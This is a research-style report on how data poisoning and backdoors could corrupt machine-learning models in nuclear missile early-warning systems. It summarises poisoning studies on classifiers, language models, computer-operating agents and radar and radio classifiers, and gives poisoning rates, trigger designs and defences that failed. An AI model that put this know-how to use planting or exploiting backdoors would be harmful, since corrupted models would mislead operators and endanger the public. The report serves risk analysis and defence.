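# Data poisoning and backdoors in the training of nuclear early-warning models

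## What do machine-learning models do in missile warning, and what are they trained on?

Nuclear early-warning systems are networks of satellites, radars, software and command posts that detect missile launches and help leaders judge whether an attack is under way. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first during the Cold War. For decades the systems' software followed rules that engineers wrote by hand, and sent a signal to a human operator if it crossed a set threshold. Machine-learning models are starting to do some of the work of sorting signals. These models learn their behavior from examples, so anyone who can change the examples can, to some degree, change what the models do.

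Data poisoning means deliberately altering training examples so that the finished model behaves wrongly. There is no public case of anyone doing this to a nuclear warning model. It is still worth considering because nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so a model meant to recognize one has to learn from substitutes (simulations, tests, exercises and launches of other kinds). People have to make those substitutes, which gives others a chance to tamper with them.

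Most of these models are classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories, here "missile" or "not a missile". A classifier learns from a training set of examples, each usually paired with a label, the answer someone recorded as correct. If a satellite detects a hot spot on a steppe and an analyst determines that it was a grass fire, the satellite recording is the example and "not a missile" is the label. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. An attacker can therefore poison the training set by altering recordings, changing labels, or adding their own examples.

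A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only under a condition the attacker chose, called the trigger. In image experiments, the trigger might be a small patch in the corner of a photograph. Crude poisoning tends to make a model visibly worse, so testers may notice it. But a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one on every ordinary test, because the testers don't know which input would set it off.

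### The warning chain

The first sign of a launch is usually the heat of the rocket motor, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect soon after the plume clears the clouds. The main American satellites for this belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), which had six in orbit in mid-2025, according to Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025). Its planned successor, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), will have two satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, and two in polar orbit. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is also developing a system of satellites in low orbit to detect and follow missiles. GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, found that the Defense Department had overestimated how ready some critical parts of that system were.

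The satellites send their data to ground stations, where software does the first sorting. It picks bright points out of the background and joins successive detections into a track, which represents one possible moving object. Sunlight on clouds, a fire or sensor noise can produce a false track, one with no missile behind it. Whatever remains after this sorting goes to a crew, which for the infrared satellites is the 11th Space Warning Squadron at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, part of Mission Delta 4. The Delta also runs two types of ground-based radar, according to Space Operations Command, the Space Force command it belonged to in 2025.

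Radar detects the missile later, once it has climbed above the radar's horizon. A radar sends out radio waves and measures their echo, so it can keep tracking an object after the motor burns out and the infrared signal fades. In December 2025, the Space Force accepted one of the newest, the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, for missile warning. It is designed to distinguish lethal objects from harmless ones. Combat Forces Command, the Space Force's operational command, describes the radar's software as "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms", which does not necessarily mean machine learning.

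Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, that the system generates an alert if the processed data cross preset thresholds, such as a strong heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. In the United States, they write, this requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems. The alert then goes to command centers such as the National Military Command Center, where senior officials compare it with other sources before deciding what to do. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system merges the raw feeds and characterizes the threat. Other software, at Strategic Command and at the US-Canadian air defense command NORAD, lays out options and their consequences for leaders who may have only minutes to decide.

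Dual phenomenology is the practice of confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and radar. It is used because a single natural event will rarely cause a false alarm in both. Sunlight reflecting off high cloud may resemble a missile plume in infrared data, but it gives radar nothing to track.

Using two sensors that rely on different physics protects well against accidents of nature. It is less clear how well this protects against corrupted software, because both sensors can still depend on the same supplier. SciTec, which writes the new infrared processing software, also won a contract in 2026 worth about $94 million to design a common digital upgrade for ground-based radars, according to its partner LeoLabs (2026). Nothing public suggests that the two programs share models or training data.

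Machine learning could be used at almost any point in this chain. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress in 2025 that AI was central to modernizing nuclear command, where it would help collect and process data, but that human judgment would remain final. Saltini and colleagues expect warning systems to use it mainly to fuse data from several sensors and reduce false positives, though they acknowledge that much of this is inference because large parts of the system are classified. Peck (2026) reported in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that in September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was soliciting AI tools to fuse sensor data on missile threats. There is only one good case of a specific warning model with published numbers.

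### False Track Reduction

False Track Reduction using Machine Learning is a Space Force project that won an internal innovation contest at Space Systems Command, the branch that buys the Space Force's equipment. The prize supplied $3 million of the project's $5.4 million budget. Northrop Grumman, a defense contractor, developed the software. Most of the public information about the project comes from an official Space Force article, *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023).

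Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which implies only about five real events a month. The team expected the workload to grow as more satellites were launched. The original announcement, the U.S. Space Force's *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition*, presented the software as a way to meet a need in 2026.

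The model works on tracks that other software has already assembled. It uses dozens of features, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify each track as real or false in real time. In a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the team found that the model could cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real events. Northrop Grumman puts the reduction at 70% on its web page *Ground Systems*, and neither organization has explained the difference. Even with an 80% reduction, operators would still face about 1,300 tracks a month, with around 240 false tracks for each real one.

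The finding of zero missed events may be weaker than it sounds, because the Space Force did not publish how many of the 100,000 tracks were real. If the study kept the ratio that operators see, about 80 were real, and a perfect score on 80 cases is still compatible with a miss rate of a few percent. The team may well have added extra real events to the sample, which would make the result stronger.

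It is also unclear what happens to a track that the model marks as false. Sodders describes software that will "significantly reduce false events presented to operators", which suggests that it filters those tracks out. John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET, a defense technology news site, that the system flags a track as unlikely to be a missile but still shows it to the operator, who decides. If the model were poisoned, a filter could remove a real launch from the screen, while a flag would leave the launch visible but mislabeled, and the crew would have a chance to disagree.

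This model could not generate false tracks of an attack in either design, because it only evaluates tracks it receives from upstream. The most it could do to make a false alarm more likely is stop removing false tracks, which would leave operators with the ones they saw before the model was added.

The case is also useful for its training data. According to Northrop Grumman, the model draws on SBIRS archives of historical real and false tracks, and Stengel likewise said it learned from real-world data. So the best-documented warning model in public view did not start from simulations. But he added that when other countries change their weapons or build new ones, "we then have to take those and add them to the training scenarios." He didn't say where those additions come from. They could be recordings if the foreign missile has already flown. Otherwise, somebody has to estimate its track,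 and the model then learns from estimates as well as real data.

There seems to be no public notice that the software entered service. Operational acceptance was due by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, an article by Reim for the trade publisher Aviation Week, also gave 2025 as the year in which the SBIRS ground stations would start using it. In April 2025 Space Systems Command announced the acceptance of new mobile ground stations for SBIRS, but that is a separate upgrade. The software may be running without an announcement, it may be late, or the Space Force may have dropped it.

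### FORGE

The Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE) is the new ground system for SBIRS and the satellites that will follow it. According to Space Systems Command, it has four parts: a software framework, the processing applications that turn sensor data into tracks and warnings, a command-and-control segment, and relay ground stations. SciTec wrote the processing applications. Raytheon helped develop the framework, and in April 2025 SciTec won a $259 million contract that included completing the framework.

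Progress has been uneven. Breaking Defense's *Firefly to buy SciTec with eye on Golden Dome* (2025) called the program "sprawling, and troubled". The squadron at Buckley accepted the hardware in April 2024 and the processing software on September 23, 2025. In October 2026, *Firefly's SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* (Griffith, 2026), an article on an investor website, reported that SciTec had added infrared data from geosynchronous orbit to the system.

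FORGE almost certainly contains machine learning. In its press release on the 2025 acceptance, SciTec (2025) advertised "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said the new processing detects fainter threats sooner and tracks them longer. These are a contractor's claims about its own product, and the release included no error rates or description of the training data. If the phrase is accurate, FORGE uses learned components at an earlier stage than False Track Reduction, possibly where the software decides whether a faint signal is present. A corrupted model at that stage could in principle create false tracks as well as lose real ones.

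SciTec also said that it can now deliver improvements continuously to the operational system. This is sensible because threats change, but it also means that the model a crew relies on next year may not be the one that passed acceptance testing, and that each retraining brings in data someone has to vouch for.

How False Track Reduction and FORGE fit together is not public. Northrop Grumman built False Track Reduction for insertion into the existing SBIRS ground software, while FORGE's processing software comes from SciTec. Neither Space Operations Command nor Space Systems Command mentioned False Track Reduction when announcing FORGE's acceptance. Space Operations Command wrote that FORGE would take in capabilities from "non-FORGE efforts", so the model could be reused there, but it is equally possible that SciTec's software makes it redundant.

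### Four kinds of training data

The data that might train a warning model come from different places, and the people who attach the labels differ too.

| Kind of data | What it consists of | Who typically produces it | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor recordings | Whatever satellites and radars picked up in normal operation | Military operating units, with the contractors that maintain their systems | The judgment of an operator or analyst, usually afterward |
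| Flight-test data | Measurements of a launch that the testers planned | The armed services and the Missile Defense Agency, which develops US interceptors, with their contractors | The test plan, and instruments on the missile and at the range |
| Exercise data | Scripted events that staff feed into working systems to train crews | Military commands and the contractors that support their exercises | The exercise script |
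| Synthetic data | Examples that a simulator computes | Contractors and government laboratories, often working from intelligence estimates of foreign missiles | The settings of the simulator |

Real and artificial data can overlap. A runner-up in the contest that False Track Reduction won was Project Paladin, a spacecraft with payloads that recreate various scenarios and stimulate sensors on the ground and in space. A satellite that picked up one of its signals would produce a real sensor recording of an artificial event. A later engineer could easily misclassify that recording unless somebody had noted the circumstances.

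Real recordings of some kinds of events are plentiful. The United States has had infrared warning satellites in orbit since 1970, when it launched the first satellite of the Defense Support Program. The Space Force retired the program's last two in September 2026. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) recounts that the program's satellites detected Iraqi missile launches during the 1991 Gulf War, as well as forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Later wars have added more recordings. Anita McCorvey, who led the False Track Reduction team, said that her staff worked beside the operators during the wars in Ukraine and Gaza to keep the warning system performing well. Countries also test long-range missiles in peacetime, and every space launch puts a large rocket plume in view of the same sensors. For the false class, thousands of new tracks are available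 each month.

No sensor has ever recorded a large nuclear attack, with hundreds of long-range missiles rising together, or warheads arriving among decoys while nuclear explosions disturb the radars and satellites meant to track them. Engineers can only simulate such an attack or piece it together from recordings of single launches. They face the same problem on a smaller scale with a missile type that has never flown. New sensors cause a milder version of the problem. Stengel pointed out that more sensitive satellites generate more false tracks. An archive from SBIRS will therefore not quite match what its successors record, and a model for a new satellite may need simulated data until enough real recordings accumulate.

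How much a model needs simulated scenes depends on its task. False Track Reduction, as described, examines one track at a time. An intercontinental missile has much the same plume in a mass attack as in a test, so a model trained on test launches might do tolerably well on each track in a real attack. This is a reason not to assume that every warning model is trained on synthetic data, though a weaker one when tracks overlap or the enemy is jamming the sensors. A model that judges the whole picture, for example by estimating whether a set of tracks amounts to a limited strike or an all-out one, would need simulated scenes because it would have no real example of an all-out strike to learn from.

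### What is public about other nuclear states

The United States publishes far more about AI in nuclear forces than any other nuclear power, which can make a general problem look like an American one. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, ranks American official coverage of the subject first and China's a distant second. In a November 2025 white paper, the Chinese government listed strategic early warning among the capabilities it is building but gave little detail. Outside analysts believe it is developing over-the-horizon radars and warning satellites. Saalman lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems in which AI supports decision making and situational awareness, based partly on technical journals and media and industry reports. Indian official sources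 deal mostly with civil nuclear plants or theoretical uses, and Indian officials are reluctant to discuss AI in nuclear forces at all.

None of this describes a particular model, its error rates or its training set. Saalman's survey does not cover Russia, France or Britain, and it is unclear whether any of them uses a learned model in its warning system. Saltini and colleagues describe Russia's nuclear command network as vast and decades old, like the American one. They consider China's much simpler and better able to adopt new technology quickly, because it has no Cold War hardware to retrofit.

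The United States has made public the existence of False Track Reduction, its headline results and the general source of its data. The Space Force has not published the full list of features, the number of real launches in the training set or the rules for adding new weapons to it. For FORGE, not even the general source of the data is public. A country that has only recently launched warning satellites has a much shorter archive than the American one, which goes back more than fifty years. If it builds such models, it will presumably depend more on simulation or on data from others.

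## How does corrupted training data change a model, and how much does it take?

Training a classifier means searching for the settings that make its average error on the training examples as small as possible. Write x for an input, y for its label, and f(x; θ) for the model's answer, where θ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the model. A loss function L assigns each answer a penalty, small if the answer matches the label and large if it doesn't. With n examples, training looks for the θ that minimizes

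J(θ) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + L(f(x₂; θ), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ)]

This formula does not depend on whether the labels are true. It gives every example the same weight, so a small group of examples barely affects the average. But that group can still determine the model's output in a part of the input space with few other examples.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier sorts points into class A and class B. It has 10,000 training examples and is flexible enough to give a different answer in each small region of the input space. One region contains 100 of the examples, all of which belong to class A. An attacker changes the labels on 60 of these to B. The model now makes 60 training errors in that region if it answers A and 40 if it answers B, so it learns to answer B there.

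The test uses 10,000 new, unaltered examples, again with 100 in that region. Before the attack, the model got 9,500 right, including all 100 in the region. After the attack, it gets those 100 wrong, so its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 94%, while its accuracy in the region falls from 100% to zero. If the attacker had scattered the same 60 changes at random, a typical group of 100 examples would have contained at most one false label, and the model would have answered as before. The attack works because the false examples have the same wrong label and are all in the same region.

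The attacker could instead create a backdoor by leaving the original data alone and adding 60 examples that are labeled B but look like A except for a mark, called the trigger. No honest example has this mark, so the model can learn to label marked examples B without making more errors on unmarked ones.

Researchers describe such an attack with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker altered or added, here 60 out of 10,060, or 0.6%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, which is still 95%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If testers put the mark on 200 new examples of class A and the model answers B for 190 of them, the rate is 95%.

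Real classifiers behave much like this. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained three simple models on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. They gave 5% of the images random wrong labels in one condition, and in another they stamped a small white square on 5% and labeled those images as zeros.

| Model | Accuracy after clean training | Accuracy with 5% wrong labels | Clean accuracy with 5% backdoored | Attack success rate |
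|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 100% |

The wrong labels visibly damaged two of the models. The backdoor worked nearly every time while doing almost no damage to any of them. Khan and Abusaqer tested no poisoning rate below 5%, so their results don't show how little poisoned data would have been enough.

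Most models can't treat each region separately as the toy classifier does, because they use the same parameters everywhere. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, worked out what happens then, under idealized conditions. If a share ε of the data is poison, training minimizes a mixture:

(1 − ε) × average loss on clean data + ε × average loss on poison

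If the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a well-defined minimum, a small poisoning rate ε moves the parameters in proportion to ε. The loss on clean data rises only with ε², because the loss is nearly flat around the minimum. Cutting the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore makes the movement 10 times smaller and the damage to clean performance 100 times smaller. Under the same assumptions, poison moves the model furthest in the directions that clean data constrain least.

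The square law is only a guide. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on corrupted text, the damage followed a power of ε, but the exponent was not a whole number and varied with model size and training time. They measured only general loss of quality, not backdoors.

### What the attacker wants and what they can change

The standard vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2e2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It sorts data poisoning by the attacker's aim.

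Availability poisoning makes a model worse at everything until it is no longer worth using, so it is usually easy to notice. The earliest research was on this type of attack. In 2006 researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms, and in 2008 others trained a spam filter on spam that contained many words from legitimate email, which made it block more real messages. In 2012 Biggio and colleagues used a more mathematical attack, choosing training points that raised the error of support vector machines, a common type of classifier at the time.

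Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers on a few inputs that the attacker has chosen in advance. A broader version affects a whole subpopulation, such as all the points in one region of the toy example. Vassilev and colleagues report that the number of poisoned examples needed is proportional to the size of the subpopulation, so attacking a small group takes few examples.

Backdoor poisoning gives the attacker more control over when the model fails, but the attacker normally needs access to both the training data and, later, the finished model's inputs, where the trigger has to appear. According to the taxonomy, no other attack in the literature needs both.

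Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced the first backdoor poisoning attack in *BadNets*. They built a classifier of American street signs that misclassified stop signs as speed limit signs when a particular sticker was present, while its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than one percentage point. When they retrained the network to recognize Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. Gu and colleagues assumed that the attacker ran the whole training process, so their results are better evidence of what a dishonest supplier could do than of what someone could do by secretly adding a few files to an honest supplier's archive.

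Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters the inputs and someone else labels them correctly, so a reviewer who checked the labels would find nothing wrong. Malware detection is a natural setting for this, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence service, which then labels it with antivirus software or by other means. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, though Vassilev and colleagues consider them more realistic.

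An attacker may not need access to the training files. Industrial plant operators often retrain their intrusion detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with gradual changes in its equipment. Someone who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to accept a later attack as normal.

How an attacker could poison a warning model would depend on their job. An analyst who labels tracks could flip the labels, while someone who supplies recordings or simulated scenes might control only the inputs.

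### How many poisoned examples are needed?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data. That requirement would make large models hard to poison, since even 0.1% of a huge dataset is a lot of text. The study was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners.

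Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

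Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach an attack success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. But the number varied between 20 and 90 when they changed only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters.

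This seems to conflict with the theory of Halder and colleagues, in which a smaller share of poisoned data changes the model less. The likely explanation is that clean examples counteract poisoned ones only when they are relevant to what the poisoned ones teach. Ordinary text never contains the trigger phrase, so adding more of it does little to weaken what the model has learned about the phrase.

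*SilentCall* (2026) supports the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset, but it does not support the figure of 250. In 161 fine-tuning runs, the researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to make hidden calls to outside software. They counted a backdoor as installed if it succeeded at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when those examples made up almost half of the dataset, and success became common only from about 1,000.

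Complicated triggers also take more examples to learn. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear in the same input. With nine strings, 10,000 training examples were too few in some runs, and with ten they were too few in most.

The most demanding test so far is in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to make a model that operates a computer run an attacker's command, using a backdoor that would survive several later stages of clean training. The backdoor survived when they poisoned 0.1% of the original training text. They gave each model 32 attempts at a task and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. By that generous measure, success rose from 13% for a model with 600 million parameters to 93% for one with 4 billion. Scores on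 ordinary tasks stayed close to those of an unpoisoned model.

The trigger in those runs was a type of file path that can turn up in normal use, so the attacker would not have to insert it into the model's inputs after training, as backdoor attacks usually require. With a rare string as the trigger, the attack's success rate on the larger model was only about 10%.

Hu and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates for the rare string, with a single run at each rate. Success fell from 20% at a rate of 0.1% to 1.4% at 0.0005%, which was 2,500 documents. Souly and colleagues needed only a tenth as many documents to produce gibberish, but that behavior was easier and had to survive less training.

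### What carries over to small sensor classifiers

A sensor classifier could take more or fewer poisoned examples to corrupt than a language model. It has far fewer parameters and often sorts measurements into only two classes. Its developers may also train it on the same data many times, whereas Souly and colleagues used each fine-tuning example once. No public experiment seems to have varied the number of poisoned examples and their share of the dataset separately on a sensor classifier. The figure of 250 therefore shouldn't be applied to sensor classifiers, particularly as 250 examples would be a noticeable 2.5% of a dataset of 10,000.

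The reason for the result is more likely to carry over. If the clean data contain nothing that resembles the trigger, a bigger clean archive may offer little protection. In the toy example, one marked point would have been enough, because no clean example contradicted it. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for simple linear models and a common type of neural network. A single poisoned example can install a backdoor with high probability if the attacker knows some general facts, such as the range of the data, the size of the training set and how the developers train the model. The paper does not study whether a filter for unusual data would catch that example.

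Experiments on image models suggest that poisoning around 1% or less of the training data can be enough to plant a backdoor. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger for an object detector was a person holding an umbrella overhead. Attack success rose with the poisoning rate and leveled off above 0.9%, while normal detection remained stable. *RPP* (2026) reports an attack success rate above 95% at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, on a dataset in which some classes were much rarer than others. Experiments on radar and radio classifiers are closer to missile warning.

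Rare classes are particularly vulnerable because errors on them have little effect on overall accuracy. If a class makes up 3% of the test data, getting every member of it wrong can't lower overall accuracy by more than three percentage points. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2026) applied this to a classifier that identifies vehicles by sound. Relabeling 48 trucks as cars altered 0.5% of the dataset but about 26% of the truck examples used for training. Afterward, the model reportedly misclassified 96% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%.

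That experiment is weak evidence. Such a complete failure is surprising when almost three-quarters of the truck labels were still correct. If the clean model had recognized most trucks, losing them should also have lowered its accuracy by about two and a half points. Dahme also reports flipping 192 truck labels in one condition, although the training set contained only about 182 trucks. These problems do not affect the arithmetic about rare classes.

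Overall accuracy is an especially misleading measure for missile warning. With about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, a model that called every track false would be right more than 99.9% of the time. False Track Reduction avoids this problem by counting missed real events separately. That count would reveal a model that had stopped recognizing launches, but probably not one with a backdoor.

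## Have poisoning and backdoors worked on radar and radio classifiers?

Poisoning and backdoor attacks have worked in the laboratory. Researchers have planted backdoors in classifiers of radio signals, radar images and short-range radar recordings, mostly with attack success rates above 80% and often with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Radar is one of the two sensor types in dual phenomenology, so this work is closer to missile warning than experiments on handwritten digits or language models are. It is still far from missile warning, because most of the attackers could change training labels, several experiments used only simulated signals, and only one team tested a physical trigger in front of a real radar.

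### What the classifiers take in

A digital radio receiver measures the incoming wave many thousands of times a second. Each measurement, called an IQ sample, is a pair of numbers (the in-phase and quadrature components) that together record the wave's strength and its phase, or where it is in its cycle. A classifier typically takes a short sequence of these samples, such as 128, and labels the type of signal. Radar receivers also record echoes as IQ samples, which other software then converts into a form that is easier to interpret.

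Most experiments on raw radio samples involve either modulation classification or device identification. Modulation classification means working out how a transmitter varies its wave to carry data, which a military needs to know before jamming or imitating an unknown signal. Device identification means recognizing an individual transmitter from small imperfections in its hardware.

Synthetic aperture radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite, and software combines the echoes into an image as sharp as one from a much larger antenna. The radar works at night and through cloud. Its images are full of speckle, a grainy noise caused by echoes interfering with each other.

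A range profile is a single line of numbers that records how strongly a target reflects at each distance from the radar, so a long object produces a different profile from a short one. According to *JointHRRP-Net* (2026), a paper on recognizing targets despite jamming, radars can produce profiles faster than images, which makes profiles useful for quick decisions.

A radar that tracks missiles could use range profiles to help tell a warhead from a decoy. Backdoor experiments on these profiles would therefore be particularly informative, but there don't seem to be any. *雷达像智能识别对抗研究进展*, a 2023 Chinese review of attacks on radar recognition, covers range profiles, but its examples are adversarial attacks, which alter the input to a trained model rather than its training data.

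### Radio signals

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu first demonstrated a backdoor attack on a radio signal classifier in 2019. Their trigger was a simple change to some of the training signals, which they relabeled as a different type of modulation. In *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) call this work pioneering but point out that the altered signals looked so unlike normal ones that existing outlier filters could easily remove them. Much of the later work has aimed to make the altered signals harder to filter out.

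In *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (2023), Huang, Liu and Wang used clean-label poisoning. Their poisoned signals would also pass a traditional statistical test of their modulation type. They trained a classifier to separate two of the 11 modulation types in RML2016.10A, a public dataset of 220,000 simulated signals. The attack succeeded almost every time, on both noisy and clear signals.

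This was an easy test for the attacker. At each noise level, the attacker poisoned 100 of the 500 training signals, which is 20% of the training set and 40% of the class the attacker wanted the model to choose. The attacker also needed a trained copy of the model to construct the poisoned signals. Huang and colleagues found that activation clustering, which looks for suspicious groupings in a model's internal responses, reliably detected the poisoned data.

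Tang and colleagues used two datasets of recordings from real radios. One had 98,304 signals in 24 types of modulation, and the other had about 2.5 million signals from 16 transmitters, all recorded from two feet away. They poisoned at most 10% of the training data, and the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on both datasets. Accuracy on clean data stayed within about half a percentage point of an unpoisoned model's. A clean-label version of the attack worked about as well.

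However, Tang and colleagues assume a very powerful attacker, a dishonest employee at a company that trains models for other people. This attacker can rewrite the training procedure and adjusts the trigger and the model together until they fit each other. The attacker controls the training even in the clean-label version. To use the backdoor later, the attacker must also compromise the victim's receiver, for example by tricking its user into installing malware. Like *BadNets*, the paper is mainly evidence about dishonest suppliers.

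Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share for language models. Tang and colleagues' experiments hint that this may not carry over to sensors. They tried poisoning rates from 1% to 10%, and when they could change labels, the attack became reliable at around 1.4% for both tasks. That is roughly 1,100 signals in the smaller training set and 28,000 in the larger one, so a fixed share fits these two results better than a fixed number. This evidence is limited because the tasks and models were different and Tang and colleagues tested nothing below 1%.

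#### Poisoning the signal before anyone records it

All of these attackers edited existing data. An organization that guards its files well might prevent that, or restore a clean copy afterward. Salmi and Bogucka therefore moved the attack earlier in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (2026, first presented at a conference in 2025). Their attacker distorts some signals before transmission, so the receiver records the trigger as part of an apparently genuine signal.

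Salmi and Bogucka tested the new attack in a simulation with 10,000 signals in 11 types of modulation. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the lowest they tried, the attack succeeded on about 95% of triggered signals. They calculated that the 2019 attack needed a rate of 12% to do as well. The new attack's success rate stayed above 92% even when the noise was about six times as strong as the signal. The poisoned model's accuracy on clean signals was within about 2% of the original model's. They also ran three common backdoor defenses, including activation clustering, and none of them detected the attack.

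It is unclear why activation clustering worked for Huang and colleagues but failed here. Salmi and Bogucka argue that it failed because their distortions resemble ones that occur naturally in radio equipment, which makes the model's internal responses to poisoned and clean signals look alike. The lower poisoning rate could also have contributed.

In the simulation, the attacker distorted the signals and also changed their labels. An attacker with only a transmitter could not change the labels unless the people building the dataset took them from whoever sent the signal.

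A foreign government can influence what missile-warning sensors record without breaking into anything, because it decides how its own missiles fly in tests, and those tests end up in other countries' archives. But it doesn't control the labels. An analyst who sees a real launch will label it a launch, so the government would have to rely on clean-label poisoning. The clean-label attacks by Huang's and Tang's teams succeeded, but they required inside knowledge of the model or control of its training. Salmi and Bogucka did not test a clean-label attack. So there is no experimental evidence that poisoning through launches alone would succeed.

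Their second paper, *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats* (2026), gives the attacker less information. The attacker can see and change the training data but knows nothing about the model's design. The attack was less effective, with between 69% and 80% of triggered signals fooling the main model over a wide range of noise levels. Two other types of model were about equally vulnerable. Accuracy on signals without the trigger barely changed.

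In this paper, Salmi and Bogucka give a poisoning ratio of about 4%, which is the portion of each signal that the attacker altered. They don't report what share of the training signals was poisoned. Their results for two of the three defenses are also identical to those in their first paper, although the attack and the simulated data are different. They don't explain the match, so it is safer to count these as one set of defense tests.

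### Radar images

Most research on recognizing targets in radar images uses one dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force distributes. It contains synthetic aperture radar images of military ground vehicles. The usual version has ten classes, including tanks, armored personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) describes MSTAR as the field's standard benchmark but notes that it has weaknesses.

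The dataset is small. Its ten classes have only 2,814 training images in total, so a poisoning rate of 1% is 28 images. Models can also do well on it without relying mainly on the vehicles. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) reports that radar-image classifiers can give more weight to the background than to the vehicle. Poisoning results from such a model are a poor guide to how a model that recognizes the vehicles themselves would respond.

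The clearest peer-reviewed backdoor study on MSTAR is *CMo-IABA*, which Zeng, Wei and colleagues published in a journal in July 2026. They used a search algorithm to find triggers that fooled the model often while changing the image as little as possible, and required the backdoored model to stay about as accurate as a clean one. They tested the attack on MSTAR and a set of ship images from the Chinese radar satellite Gaofen-3, and it beat five existing backdoor attacks on both success rate and invisibility. The tests covered six types of neural network, which makes it less likely that the vulnerability is specific to one model design.

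Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, studied federated learning, in which several organizations each train a copy of the model on their own images and a central server combines the copies without seeing the images. This would suit agencies or allies that want to share a model without sharing their data, but the people running the server can't inspect the training images.

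In the experiments, ten participants trained a model on MSTAR over 200 rounds. Some malicious participants put a trigger in part of their data. When they poisoned 10% of their data and the server had no defense, 88.5% of images with the trigger fooled the combined model. The model's accuracy on clean images was 91.2%, compared with about 95% without an attack.

The attack succeeded 85.2% of the time when one participant in ten was malicious. Participants held about 280 images on average, and Hou and colleagues tested local poisoning rates between 10% and 50%, so the malicious participant probably altered between 28 and 140 images. That is a small number, but a participant in federated learning has more influence than someone who only adds images to an archive, because it sends the server a trained copy of the model and can do so again in later rounds.

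Attacks also worked when the malicious participants acted in only one round, succeeding more than 92% of the time in every undefended MSTAR test. A developer who regularly updates a model with contributions from several suppliers might therefore have to worry about a single bad update as well as a long campaign.

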